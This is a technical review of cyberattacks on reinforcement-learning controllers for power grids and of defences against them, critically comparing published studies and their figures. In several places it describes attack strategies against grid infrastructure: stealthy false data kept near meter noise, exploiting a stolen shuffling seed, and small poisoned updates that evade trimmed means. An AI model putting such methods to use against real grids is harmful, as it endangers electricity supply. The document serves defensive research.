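Some changes in voltage angles barely affect meter readings. An attacker can use them to distort the state estimate while keeping the false data close to the level of meter noise. In one test by Li, Xiao and colleagues, such an attack shifted the estimated state by more than 5% while the residual stayed at about 0.00005.

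Their detector, PCNSA, learns the relations between readings from recent data, so it doesn't need to know H. It works as follows:

1. It scales each set of readings to the same overall size and subtracts the average set.
2. A standard technique called singular value decomposition finds the patterns in which the readings vary together and ranks them by strength.
3. The detector treats the strongest n − 1 patterns as normal grid behaviour, where n here counts every bus. The rest should contain little more than noise.
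4. It measures how much of each set of readings falls into the remaining patterns and raises an alarm if the amount is above a threshold.

In the triangle, two patterns describe every combination of flows that satisfies the relation. The third measures P₁₂ − P₁₃ + P₂₃, which should be close to zero. Machine learning programs often rescale each meter's readings separately, which would alter this relation, but scaling all the readings by the same number preserves it.

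This method can detect an attack that the residual can't, even though false data of the form Hc also satisfies the relation. Li, Xiao and colleagues point out that an attacker usually has to estimate H from noisy data, and the errors in that estimate leave a trace. The trace shrinks as the attacker collects more data, and in the linear model it disappears if the attacker knows H exactly. The detector may also benefit from treating the directions this attack uses as noise, since normal operation barely moves the readings in those directions.

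Tests on grids of 14, 30, 57 and 118 buses compared PCNSA with four other learned detectors. Isolation Forest, which looks for statistical outliers, missed the attack on every grid. A recurrent network and a transformer performed about as well as PCNSA on the smallest grid, but on larger ones they failed to locate the attack period and raised false alarms afterwards. An autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct normal data, did better on the larger grids but missed the attack on the smallest. PCNSA marked the attack period on all four grids. With the full nonlinear power flow equations, its scores varied more, but the attack was still visible in them.

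PCNSA works with meter noise of up to about 0.01 p.u., which is typical of high-quality grid sensors. Above this, the attack becomes hard to distinguish from normal variation, and at about 0.08 p.u. an attacker can shift the state of the 14-bus grid by 5% undetected. Missing meters matter less on large grids. On the 118-bus grid, the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are real, fell by less than 0.2 with up to 134 meters missing.

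Li, Xiao and colleagues describe the false-positive rate as low but give no figure. Their method for choosing the threshold may also cause problems in normal operation. It divides the scores into a low group and a high group, which works when the data include an attack. On a day without one, it could still place ordinary readings in the high group, so an operator would need to fix the threshold in advance. The tests, like those of the earlier neural network, cover state estimation but not an RL controller.

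### Changing the grid or relabelling its sensors

An attacker needs to know the current relations between readings to make false data fit. *Moving target defence* changes those relations from time to time. One version adjusts the reactance of a line, which affects how much power flows through it. If the operator halves the reactance of line 1–2 in the triangle, the relation becomes

0.5P₁₂ − P₁₃ + P₂₃ = 0.

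An attacker who still adds 10 MW to lines 1–2 and 1–3 is now off by 5 MW, which produces a residual. The method needs special equipment on the lines, and it redirects real power, which can increase losses.

*ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) shuffles the sensors' identity labels rather than changing the lines. If the labels for lines 1–3 and 2–3 are swapped, the attacker's extra 10 MW appears in the readings for lines 1–2 and 2–3. The readings then violate the original relation by 20 MW, so ordinary bad data detection can catch the attack.

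The control room has to put the readings back in order before using them. It can do this with a secret number, or seed, shared with the device that collects the readings, or by predicting each sensor's value and matching the incoming readings to the predictions. The second method doesn't need a secret but takes about 60 times as long. In ROAM, a deep Q-network chooses how many labels to shuffle, which ones, and how many to restore by each method. Its reward rises with detection and falls with computing delay, the amount of shuffling and the attacker's accuracy.

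Haider and colleagues tested this on three grids with 500 prepared attack scenarios. They also used SAC to train an adaptive attacker that could observe how much the defender had shuffled, and fine-tuned the defender against an earlier version of that attacker. In the table, a "stealthy" attack is one that reaches its intended sensor and escapes detection. The last column shows the error in the recovered readings at the attacker's chosen targets.

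| Test grid | Attacker | Detection rate | Stealthy attacks | Error in recovered readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | Prepared scenarios | 93.2% | 2.2% | 14.6% |
| 14-bus | Adaptive | 92.5% | 2.6% | 38.2% |
| 57-bus | Prepared scenarios | 93.6% | 2.9% | 31.9% |
| 57-bus | Adaptive | 93.8% | 1.8% | 57.8% |
| 118-bus | Prepared scenarios | 93.4% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| 118-bus | Adaptive | 92.1% | 1.1% | 20.6% |

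Without shuffling, ordinary detection caught 69.4% of the attacks on the 14-bus grid, and the other 30.6% were stealthy. The improvement from shuffling is substantial, but the definition of stealthy makes it look larger than it is, because it excludes false readings that land on the wrong sensor and escape detection. Those readings can still mislead whatever uses them.

For a controller, the error in the recovered readings (last column) matters more than the detection rate. The adaptive attacker barely changed the share of attacks caught but roughly doubled or quadrupled this error. An RL controller that receives the recovered readings would still act on badly distorted data, even if the control room knows about the attack.

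The method is also vulnerable if an attacker steals the seed. When 20% of labels were shuffled and recovery relied only on the seed, the share of stealthy attacks with a stolen seed rose to 46.2%, higher than with no shuffling. Restoring some sensors by prediction should limit the damage, but Haider and colleagues did not test the combined method with a stolen seed.

ROAM also ran on a real-time simulator of the 118-bus grid with 18 virtual sensors and one physical one. The detection rate reached 83.2% by the end of the session, about ten percentage points lower than in the simulations. Each shuffle took 18 milliseconds on average. The gap before the control room processed the first readings under the new labels averaged 78 milliseconds, with a maximum of 383 milliseconds, in a three-second cycle.

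ROAM needs no changes to the sensors, so running it mainly adds computation and delay. Haider and colleagues do not report its financial cost or false-alarm rate. Their study uses RL to defend state estimation and conventional generation control, rather than an RL controller.

### Secret test signals in a virtual power plant

A virtual power plant coordinates many small devices, such as customers' solar panels and batteries, as if they were one power station. Its operator usually has no model of the local feeder and so can't calculate a residual. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (Algikar, Fenu and colleagues, 2026) proposes making small secret changes to the devices' power output and checking whether voltages elsewhere respond as expected.

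For small changes, the voltage response at another device is roughly

ΔV = x_p ΔP + x_q ΔQ + noise,

where ΔP and ΔQ are the changes in active and reactive power. The operator estimates x_p and x_q from earlier tests under normal conditions. The detector then multiplies each measured voltage change by the expected one and adds up the results. Suppose the expected changes are +1, −1, −1 and +1 volts. Measured changes of +1.3, −0.8, −1.1 and +0.6 give a total of 3.8, close to the 4 expected. Invented changes of +0.4, +0.3, −0.5 and −0.2 give 0.4, which suggests that the readings are false.

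The method works best against an attacker who replaces the real readings or blocks new ones so that old values repeat. An attacker who adds a steady 5 volts to every real reading leaves the response to the test signal intact, because the detector measures only changes. The false-measurement attacks in this study also add an offset to the real readings, which rises smoothly to its full level, so the test signal alone should give little warning after that rise.

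An RL agent chooses the size of the signals, balancing detection against disturbance to the grid. A game-theoretic program estimates what kind of attacker is present and how that attacker would respond, and gives the agent a suggestion. Algikar and colleagues tested this on a 13-bus feeder with seven devices and a 123-bus feeder with 62 devices. The attacks falsified voltages, altered devices' power settings or blocked data.

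The main results are macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for the three attack types. They measure how well the system identifies the type of attack, so a system that detected every attack but confused the types would score poorly. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over ten runs with an attacker whose behaviour changed over time. TD3 is a refinement of DDPG.

| Method | 13-bus feeder | 123-bus feeder |
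|---|---|---|
| TD3 with game-theoretic guidance | 0.65 ± 0.14 | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
| TD3 alone | 0.57 ± 0.16 | 0.51 ± 0.18 |
| PPO with game-theoretic guidance | 0.57 ± 0.20 | 0.65 ± 0.24 |
| PPO alone | 0.63 ± 0.17 | 0.66 ± 0.23 |
| Random test signals | 0.61 ± 0.08 | 0.50 ± 0.24 |
| Fixed threshold | 0.09 ± 0.15 | 0.27 ± 0.14 |

On the smaller feeder, the best method's lead over random signals is well within the variation between runs, but the lead is clearer on the larger feeder. Game-theoretic guidance helped TD3 but not PPO, so it isn't a reliable improvement. On the larger feeder, the guided TD3 signals were only 0.14 decibels (about 3%) stronger relative to noise than those of TD3 alone, which seems too little to explain the 0.18 gain in score.

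The best method scored no lower after the researchers rewired the feeders without recalibrating the detector. This is useful because feeders change often, but the researchers warn that larger changes could make the estimated coefficients wrong. They did not test attacks coordinated across several devices or an attacker who tries to imitate the expected response.

Algikar and colleagues do not report what the method costs to run or how much energy it uses. The learned signals shrank about tenfold during training without reducing detection, but guided TD3 used consistently larger signals than TD3 alone on the 123-bus feeder. Large or frequent signals could strain inverters or breach power quality limits. The calculations are fast enough for a virtual power plant that updates its devices every five minutes.

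The study doesn't protect an RL controller either, since it uses RL only to design the test signals. If the method were placed in front of one that adjusts voltage quickly, the controller could react to the test signal and partly cancel the response that the detector relies on.

### Why a 1% false-alarm rate is too high

Algikar and colleagues set a "false-alarm probability" in advance, but they use the term for the chance of a missed attack, in which the detector finds the expected response even though an attack is under way. A false alarm in the usual sense occurs when the detector fails to find a response that is present. By their formula, with the setting at 1%, this would happen in 63% of normal checks if the total response were four times the noise level, and in 0.4% if it were ten times. Reducing these false alarms therefore takes larger signals or longer tests.

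Even a low rate produces many alarms when checks are frequent. A system that checks every five minutes makes 288 checks a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate gives about three false alarms a day. Suppose that one interval in 10,000 is under attack and the detector catches 95% of those. Over 100 days:

- the detector makes 28,800 checks;
- about 2.9 of them occur during an attack, and it catches 2.7;
- about 288 of the normal checks raise a false alarm.

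Fewer than 1% of alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one false alarm every five weeks.

Tests with equal numbers of normal and falsified readings understate the share of alarms that would be false when attacks are rare. Li, Yang and colleagues report accuracy and recall that imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.8% for their original detector. More than 99% of its alarms were real in their test, but only about 1.2% would be real if one interval in 10,000 were attacked. Running many detectors at once also makes false alarms more frequent. If each of 123 buses had its own independent detector with a 1% false-alarm rate, at least one would raise a false alarm in 71% of checks.

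An operator could wait for two alarms in a row before responding. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce false alarms from three a day to about one every five weeks, and an attack that lasted two hours would still be almost certain to trigger the rule. But false alarms often cluster, because an unusual load or a drifting sensor can persist for hours. Waiting for a second alarm also gives the attacker at least five more minutes.

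### What to do after an alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to hold the last action. With three false alarms a day and a five-minute hold after each, the controller loses only 15 minutes of normal operation a day. Holding suits a battery or tap changer when conditions change slowly. It works badly if clouds are moving over a feeder with many solar panels, or if the last action was a response to false data.

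A fallback controller can keep responding to the grid, but it should use different readings from the ones under suspicion. The fallback in the Darmstadt factory, by contrast, depended on a temperature that the RL controller also used. A solar inverter, for instance, can adjust its reactive power using only the voltage at its own terminals.

False alarms can make a fallback expensive. If it raises operating costs by 5% and runs for an hour after each alarm, three false alarms a day add about 0.6% to total costs. If one interval in 10,000 is attacked, the attack would have to cost more than 60 times as much as normal operation while it lasted for the fallback to pay for itself. An attack that could cause a blackout might cost that much, but the stealthy attack on Broda-Milian and colleagues' discrete battery controller raised electricity use by about 3%, which is too little to justify the fallback.

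The control room can also correct the readings and leave the RL controller in charge. If too many sensors are suspect, ROAM mixes the recovered readings z with predicted ones z̃:

αz + (1 − α)z̃.

The weight α on the sensor reading falls as the share of suspect sensors rises. If α is 0.6, a false reading of 60 MW and a correct prediction of 50 MW give 56 MW, so 6 MW of the 10 MW error remains. Relying entirely on predictions would remove the false reading but also hide any real change that the predictions missed. An attacker who had slowly altered the past data could distort the predictions too.

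### Emergency control, when there is no time to check

After a serious fault, a controller may have only seconds to disconnect some customers' demand and stop grid voltage from collapsing. If it repeated its last action, it could end up doing nothing during the collapse, and a person would have no time to investigate an alarm.

Wan, Zeng and Sun (2022) studied this case in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control for Low Carbon Power Systems*, presented at the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI. Their attacks falsify the controller's readings so that its actions fail to restabilise the grid. Unlike the detectors above, their defence protects an RL controller. It modifies the readings according to the distance between successive states before the controller uses them. They tested the attacks and the defence on a standard IEEE reliability test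 system, with white-box and black-box attackers.

Correcting the readings automatically suits urgent decisions because the controller can keep working. But real emergencies also cause sudden changes. If a fault lowers the voltage from 1.00 to 0.75 p.u. and a simple filter allows a change of only 0.05 per step, the controller would not receive the true value until the fifth step, when it might be too late to act. A looser limit would let the real drop through sooner but would also admit more false data.

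Frequent readings make it easier to tell real changes from false data, because a real change is then spread over many small steps. In Haider and colleagues' simulations, with readings 17 to 33 milliseconds apart, the estimated state changed by less than 3.1% between readings, even after the loss of a grid element. A virtual power plant's five-minute checks would be far too infrequent to capture these small steps.

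Detectors that rely on the grid equations can also raise false alarms just after a fault. If line 2–3 in the triangle opens while the power entering and leaving each bus stays the same, the true flows become −10, 80 and 0 MW. Correct readings will then miss the old relation by 90 MW, six times the mismatch caused by the broken meter, and will look like an attack until the detector takes the open line into account.

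Requiring stronger evidence for actions that are harder to reverse could limit the harm from false data. The controller could still raise an inverter's reactive power when readings are suspect, because that is easy to undo. Before disconnecting customers, the system could require a matching low-voltage reading from a relay at the site, which would be harder for an attacker on the communication network to falsify.

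## Compromised participants: defences for multi-agent control and shared training

Accurate sensor readings do not protect a system if an attacker has taken over the controller that receives them, or if someone has supplied training data that teaches the policy to respond badly to them. When several controllers or owners work together, the operator therefore has to check the participants' behaviour as well as the sensor data.

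In *cooperative multi-agent RL*, each agent acts on its own observations and all agents share a reward. One hostile agent can lower that reward for everyone, much as one malicious building disrupted the whole group in CityLearn.

### Four generators in an islanded microgrid

A microgrid is a small grid that can run by itself ("islanded") when the main grid is unavailable. Shereen, Kazari and Dán (2023) simulated a microgrid with four inverter-based generators in *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control*, a study from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. Each generator has its own RL agent, which adjusts the generator's voltage target every 5 milliseconds and sees only the latest and previous readings of that generator's voltage and frequency.

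The attacker falsifies these readings by up to 0.1 p.u. for voltage and 0.6 Hz for frequency, which misleads the agents but does not give it direct control of them. The researchers trained the attacker with PPO to push all four voltages as far from nominal as possible.

The study compared two learned controllers, trained with PPO and a related algorithm, A2C, with a model-based controller. The model-based controller uses readings from neighbouring generators as well as local ones. A robust version of it discards neighbours' readings that are unusually high or low, but this version needs more communication links than the microgrid had, so in practice it used only local readings. The table shows the largest voltage deviation, in p.u., with all four generators under attack.

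| Attack trained against | Model-based | Model-based, local readings only | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 0.166 | 0.133 | 0.089 | 0.066 |
| Model-based, local readings only | 0.169 | 0.133 | 0.087 | 0.064 |
| A2C | 0.144 | 0.114 | 0.068 | 0.056 |
| PPO | 0.143 | 0.105 | 0.064 | 0.048 |

The learned controllers did better against every attack. But against PPO, the attack trained on it was the least effective, and an attack trained on the model-based controller pushed the deviation from 0.048 to 0.066, outside the usual 5% band. Shereen and colleagues suggest that the learned controllers' more random output makes it harder for an attacker to learn. Some of these controllers' apparent robustness may therefore come from a poorly trained attacker.

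Falsifying the readings of two generators did almost as much harm as falsifying all four, so an operator who secured the meters at only half the generators would gain little.

Taher and Sarwat (2026), in *Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids*, examine a similar problem with six inverter-based resources on a 14-bus microgrid. The study measures vulnerability and doesn't propose a defence.

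### Agents that predict each other's actions

The same KTH researchers developed a detector for hijacked agents, but tested it on games and simulated robots instead of a grid. In *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023) point out that an agent that checks only its own inputs can't protect the group from an attacker who controls its actions. In their method, each agent instead learns to predict its neighbours' actions from its own observations, and raises an alarm if a neighbour repeatedly takes actions with a low predicted probability.

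The 2023 version works with a fixed menu of actions. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to continuous settings, such as an inverter's output:

1. A neural network predicts the neighbour's next action as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, which describes how much the settings vary and how they vary together.
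2. When the neighbour takes action a, the detector calculates a normality score, z = −½(a − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ).
3. If the prediction is right, z averages −d/2 with a variance of d/2, where d is the number of settings.
4. A running total called CUSUM adds up deviations from this average, minus a small allowance each time, and triggers an alarm above a threshold.

Suppose the detector expects an inverter setting of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A setting of 0.3 gives a score of −0.5, which is the expected average. A setting of 0.5 gives −4.5, which is 5.7 of the score's standard deviations below average. With an allowance of 0.5, the second setting adds about 5.2 to the running total, while the first lowers it by 0.5. Because these amounts accumulate, a persistent deviation can raise an alarm even if no single action is extreme.

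The table shows the team's reward in three of the four test environments and the detector's AUC. AUC is the chance that the detector gives an attacked episode a higher anomaly score than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The evasive attackers knew the detection method and trained to keep their anomaly scores close to normal.

| Attack on one agent | Multiwalker reward | AUC | Tag reward | AUC | Pistonball reward | AUC |
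|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12.7 | – | 101.8 | – | 228.6 | – |
| Trained for maximum harm | −107.6 | 0.996 | 64.9 | 0.993 | 83.1 | 0.999 |
| Random actions | −75.6 | 0.995 | 68.1 | 0.843 | 202.1 | 0.997 |
| Small changes to each action | −42.7 | 0.674 | 90.4 | 0.653 | 215.1 | 0.581 |
| Evasive, first version | −96.9 | 0.929 | 65.1 | 0.988 | 95.5 | 0.907 |
| Evasive, second version | −89.6 | 0.954 | 69.2 | 0.968 | 139.3 | 0.876 |

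In Multiwalker, small changes to each action did nearly a third as much damage as the worst attack, and the detector was only modestly better than guessing. Kazari and colleagues' conclusion that only attacks with very limited impact can stay hidden is too optimistic here. In one game from the 2023 study, an evasive attacker did as much harm as an unrestricted one and was detected only about 20% of the time. The researchers suggest that the agents' observations may have had too little in common, or that the task needed such close coordination that even a small deviation was harmful.

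The detector would also need extra communication or metering on a real feeder, because each agent has to know what its neighbours did and a hijacked inverter could misreport its own settings. With K agents, the method can require K(K − 1) prediction networks, or 380 for the 20 inverters in Chung and Zhang's voltage study. Sharing one network among all the agents that watch the same neighbour reduces this to 20. Shared networks worked about as well as separate ones in the tests, but they require the agents' observations to be the same size and of a similar kind.

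In the tests, an alarm from any one honest agent counted as a detection. An operator wouldn't know which agents were honest, so a hijacked agent could raise false alarms about its neighbours and have them disconnected. Requiring two agents to raise the same alarm would prevent this if only one is hijacked, but would probably delay detection.

### Small errors that add up in distribution dispatch

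In *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dai, Tan and colleagues (2026) study a group of agents that dispatch equipment on a distribution network. One version of their attack changes a single agent's behaviour as much as possible, and another pushes all the agents' actions in the same direction.

The direction of the agents' errors matters. Suppose 20 inverters each make an error that changes the voltage at the end of a feeder by 0.003 p.u. If the errors are independent and equally likely to raise or lower the voltage, they mostly cancel out, and the total is typically about 0.013 p.u. If they all raise it, the total is 0.06 p.u., enough to take a bus from nominal voltage to above the 5% limit, even though each agent's own error could look harmless.

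Even small attacks significantly increased power losses and caused overvoltage, doing more harm than random noise or the fast gradient sign method. Dai and colleagues report that adding a term called gradient levelling regularisation to training effectively mitigates the attacks. Like the smoothness penalty for the integrated energy scheduler, this defence makes the policy itself more robust, so it can't restrain an agent whose policy an attacker has replaced.

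### Poisoned data from a few microgrids

*Adversarial Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-Driven Energy Pricing* (Gunn, Jang and colleagues, 2022) studies an attack during training, unlike the experiments above, where the attack begins afterwards. An RL agent learns to set energy prices using data from many microgrid controllers. Each controller supplies trajectories, or records of what happened over time. The training program uses them to estimate a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the policy. The attacker alters some trajectories so that the gradient estimated from them points the opposite way.

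Suppose ten controllers supply data and each honest one contributes a gradient of +1. If one reports −1 instead, the average falls from 1 to 0.8 and learning slows. If it reports −20, the average becomes −1.1 and the policy gets worse with each update.

Gunn and colleagues found that corrupting data from a small fraction of the controllers significantly slowed learning, and that larger changes caused the pricing agent to operate at a loss. Customers with their own generation also paid more for energy, used their batteries less and had higher peak demand.

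Their defence finds the trajectories that most influence the gradient and removes them from the training data. In the example, it would remove the −20 and restore the average to 1. A test based on size alone would miss a value of −1, which is no larger in magnitude than the honest values. An attacker could therefore still slow learning with small values, but would find it much harder to reverse it.

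Removing influential data can also remove useful data. A microgrid that goes through a rare heatwave may produce the most influential trajectory of the year because the policy has the most to learn from it.

### Trimmed-mean aggregation

In *federated learning*, each participant trains a copy of the model on its own private data and sends only the changes to the model's parameters to a central server, which averages them. The server can't inspect the data behind an update, so it needs a way of averaging that still works if some participants send false updates. Computer scientists use the term *Byzantine* for a participant that may send anything.

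A *trimmed mean* removes the highest and lowest values before averaging. Suppose five microgrids propose these changes to one parameter:

−10, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2

The ordinary mean is −1.16, so one hostile microgrid reverses the update. Removing the lowest and highest values leaves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, whose mean of 1.0 is close to the four honest values' mean of 1.05. The server repeats the calculation for every parameter.

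If there are no more hostile participants than values removed from each end, the mean of the remaining values always lies within the range of the honest values. If the values are −10, −10, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and both −10s are hostile, removing one value from each end still leaves a −10, and the mean is −2.63.

A careful attacker can also send values close to the honest ones. Sending 0.8 instead of −10 gives the same trimmed mean of 1.0, slightly below the honest mean, but would attract much less attention. Small errors like this could steer the model if repeated over many rounds.

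### A federated defence for four microgrids

*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (Peivand and Nosratabadi, 2026) uses a trimmed mean in a method called BR-FedMAPPO. Each of four microgrids has a PPO agent. The agents share the first layers of their neural networks, which process the readings, but each keeps its own final layers because the microgrids have different equipment.

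The learned policy controls the batteries and the power exchanged with neighbouring microgrids. It also handles part of the defence, changing line reactances as a moving target defence and deciding when to disconnect its microgrid from the others. A separate detector combines four statistical tests for false data and gives the policy a measure of how suspicious the readings are.

The server discards the highest quarter and the lowest quarter of the values and averages the rest. With four microgrids, it averages the middle two values, so it can discard an extreme value from one hostile microgrid. But the paper claims that training converges only if fewer than a quarter of the participants are hostile, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover even one hostile microgrid in the tested group of four.

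The server also gives each microgrid a weight equal to its reward multiplied by a detection score, F1 × (1 − false-positive rate), and scales the weights to add up to one. This should reduce the influence of microgrids that raise many false alarms. But each microgrid reports its own reward and detection score, so a hostile one could gain influence by overstating them. It is also unclear how the weights and trimming combine. Read literally, the published formula applies the weights to a trimmed mean that is the same for every microgrid, so the weights would have no effect.

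In a direct poisoning test, BR-FedMAPPO reduced the error in the combined update by 98.62% compared with ordinary averaging. The false updates were about 22 to 131 times the normal size, so they were easy to tell apart from honest ones. Peivand and Nosratabadi don't report how the poisoning affected voltages or costs.

A separate benchmark, apparently without poisoning, indicates how much the results vary. On the 118-bus networks, the reward was 929 with the median and 1,100 with the trimmed mean, even though these are the same calculation when there are four participants and one value is removed from each end. The gap probably reflects chance or a difference in the software. The reward was 980 with BR-FedMAPPO's rule and 1,083 with ordinary averaging, but differences of this size are weak evidence about which rule is better.

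### Detection, false alarms and cost

Peivand and Nosratabadi also compared federated training with training each microgrid separately. The recall figures count attacked time steps.

| Measure | 30-bus, separate | 30-bus, federated | 118-bus, separate | 118-bus, federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 54.2% | 54.8% | 54.6% | 55.3% |
| Detection score | 0.696 | 0.698 | 0.646 | 0.621 |
| False-positive rate | 1.3% | 1.4% | 8.8% | 14.2% |
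| Recall lost on an unfamiliar microgrid (percentage points) | 1.17 | 0.89 | 5.36 | 1.61 |

Sharing barely improved recall. On the larger networks, it raised the false-positive rate by more than half and lowered the detection score. The clearest benefit was that a policy trained in one microgrid worked better in another, which would help when a new microgrid joins the group.

Recall is low partly because the detector flagged only 4–11% of the steps in attacks that altered a few unrelated readings. It caught at least 95% of these attacks when detection was counted per attack instead of per step.

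The false-positive rate of 14.2% is harder to dismiss, because it would give a microgrid about seven false alarms in a 48-step episode without an attack. The reported precision is still 93.7% because attacks were so frequent in the tests. The precision, recall and false-positive rate together imply that an attack was under way in nearly 80% of the steps.

Peivand and Nosratabadi report that 77.8% of disconnections on the 118-bus networks coincided with an attack, and they take this as evidence that the policy responds to attacks. But if attacks were present almost 80% of the time, disconnecting at random would produce about the same figure.

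Federated training increased disconnections from 2,811 to 4,649 and unserved energy from 1.79 to 2.97 MWh. It lowered the extra operating cost by 2% to 39% in seven of the eight microgrids tested, but raised it by 9% in the eighth. These figures compare two versions of the defence, so they don't show how the defence compares with having none.

Disconnecting one microgrid also affects the others. Peivand and Nosratabadi put the increase in neighbours' operating costs at 1.66%, based on a mean change of about $3,200 an hour. That percentage matches the change divided by the baseline cost of three microgrids. Dividing by the cost of one would give about 5%.

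### Honest outliers and shared suppliers

Trimming discards information even when every participant is honest. With four participants and one value removed from each end, the server discards half of the proposed values for every parameter in every round. A microgrid with unusual equipment or demand may have its values discarded nearly every time, so the shared model learns little from it. BR-FedMAPPO's private final layers should help such a microgrid adapt, but they still depend on what the shared part of the network has learned.

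The server can discard a smaller share of the values when there are more participants. With 40 microgrids, it could tolerate two hostile participants by removing the two highest and two lowest values, only 10% of the total. Sievers (2026) tested larger groups, weighted averaging and retraining on local data as defences for federated energy forecasting without RL. These defences substantially reduced the effect of attacks and sometimes improved accuracy under normal conditions.

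A larger group is safer only if its members are hard to compromise together. If 25 of 40 microgrids use the same supplier's software, one malicious update could compromise all 25. The 15 uncompromised microgrids would then be the outliers, and a trimmed mean would follow the attacker's values. An operator would need to count independent suppliers and owners, as well as participants, before choosing how many values to trim.

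## Comparing performance kept, cost and strength of test

Studies of defences report competition points, voltage violations, profits, electricity use or detection rates, so their headline results are hard to compare. A simple common measure is the *recovery share*, the part of the loss caused by an attack that a defence wins back:

recovery share = (D − A) / (C − A).

Here C is the undefended controller's clean score, A is its score under attack, and D is the defended controller's score under the same attack. A share of 0% means the defence made no difference, and 100% means it restored the undefended clean score. A negative share means the defence made performance under attack worse.

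### Recovery shares in three studies

Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a transmission controller against an opponent that cuts lines. The attack lowered the undefended controller's score from 41.2 to −76.5. The defended controller scored −39.0 under attack, recovering 32% of the loss. Chung and Zhang trained a voltage controller on falsified readings. Their attack lowered the undefended controller's daily score from −7.11 to −19.96. The defended controller scored −8.49 under attack, recovering 89% of the loss.

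A study from outside energy shows how much a defence's results can depend on the task alone. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) protected a simulated self-driving car by passing its falsified readings through three filters and averaging the outputs. They tested the same defence on motorway driving and on merging into traffic.

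| Study | Defence | Attack in the test | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Training against a learned opponent | The same opponent | 32% |
| Pan and colleagues | Training against a learned opponent | Random line cuts | 42% |
| Pan and colleagues | Training against random cuts | Learned opponent | −8% |
| Chung and Zhang | Training on PGD | PGD | 89% |
| Chung and Zhang | Training on FGSM | PGD | 75% |
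| Mohan and colleagues | Three filters, motorway | FGSM | 51% |
| Mohan and colleagues | Three filters, merging | FGSM | 95% |

Mohan and colleagues describe the motorway result as a recovery of more than 60% of the original performance. The defended car's score under attack was 60% of the clean score, but the undefended car still kept 19%. The defence therefore recovered about half of the performance lost to the attack.

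The table does not rank the methods, because the tests differ. Cutting a line removes grid capacity that no policy can restore, whereas a false voltage reading leaves the grid intact. Schott and colleagues point out that some attacks make a task unsolvable even for the best policy adapted to them, so the highest possible share in the line-cutting test may be well below 100%. The attack budgets also have no common unit, since one test allowed a line cut every 50 steps and the other a change of 0.1 in every voltage reading.

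Dividing by the loss removes the units of the reward, so counting in dollars instead of points would give the same share. But the share still depends on what the reward measures. Measured in steps of operation, the undefended transmission controller fell from 738 to 46 under attack and the defended one reached 333, a share of 41%. In the voltage study, the defense reduced violations under attack from 5,437 to zero. The undefended controller had 650 even without an attack, so the share by that measure is 114%.

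### When a defence pays for itself

The recovery share leaves out what a defence costs on ordinary days. Suppose a defence costs c in a normal hour and saves d in an attacked hour, and a share p of all hours comes under attack. On average the defence pays if pd is greater than (1 − p)c, which is the same as

p > c / (c + d).

Suppose Chung and Zhang's test included a crude rule that ignores every reading and scores −9.00 each day, attacked or not. Its recovery share would be 85%, close to the trained controller's 89%. But the rule would lower the score by 1.89 on every normal day and raise it by 10.96 on every attacked day, so it would improve the total only if attacks took up more than 15% of days, or about 54 days a year.

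An operator who knows c but not d can use the rule to find the smallest d that would justify the defence. On the largest feeder in Chen, Cai and Meliopoulos's study, the robust voltage controller wasted about $0.84 more in electricity per hour than the ordinary one. If attacks took up ten hours a year, the robust controller would have to save at least $735 in each of those hours to cover its extra cost in the other 8,750. The study didn't test the controller against an attacker, so it is unknown whether it would save that much.

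The cost c should include extra switching, the hours a fallback controller runs because of false alarms, and the price of training spread over the controller's working life. The saving d is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. When c is much smaller than d, an attacker who halves d roughly doubles the break-even point. The rule compares averages, but a utility may reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a blackout.

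### Why the clean cost is often missing

The clean score rose after adversarial training in both Pan and colleagues' study and Chung and Zhang's, possibly because the baselines were under-trained. The cost c is then negative, so under the rule, the defence is worth using even if no attack ever happens.

A slightly undertrained baseline can change whether a defence appears worthwhile. Suppose longer training would have brought Chung and Zhang's undefended controller to −6.40 a day without changing its score under attack. The defended controller's −6.73 would then be 0.33 a day worse, and the defence would be worthwhile only if attacks occurred on more than 2.8% of days, or about ten a year.

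Other studies, including those by Algikar and colleagues and by Peivand and Nosratabadi, do not report how much performance their defences lose when there is no attack. Mohan and colleagues also give no attack-free result for their filters, although the filters alter true readings too and probably do some harm. These studies mainly test whether a defence works under attack, and it is easy to leave the attack-free loss out of such a comparison.

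Reporting only the best training runs can also hide how much performance a defence gives up. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a procedure that takes a large set of training runs, keeps the controllers that perform well without an attack, and reports the one that does best under attack. This is a sensible way to compare methods at their best, but an operator who trains a single controller should expect worse results.

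Evidence from elsewhere in deep RL suggests that defences commonly reduce clean performance, meaning performance when there is no attack. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark covering three learning algorithms, found that some widely used defences reduced it significantly, and the results depended heavily on the task and the policy. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), a simulated running robot that collected its training data without an adversary scored well in clean conditions but did much worse under strong attacks. When an energy study does not report how a defence affects clean performance, it is safer to treat the loss as unknown than as zero.

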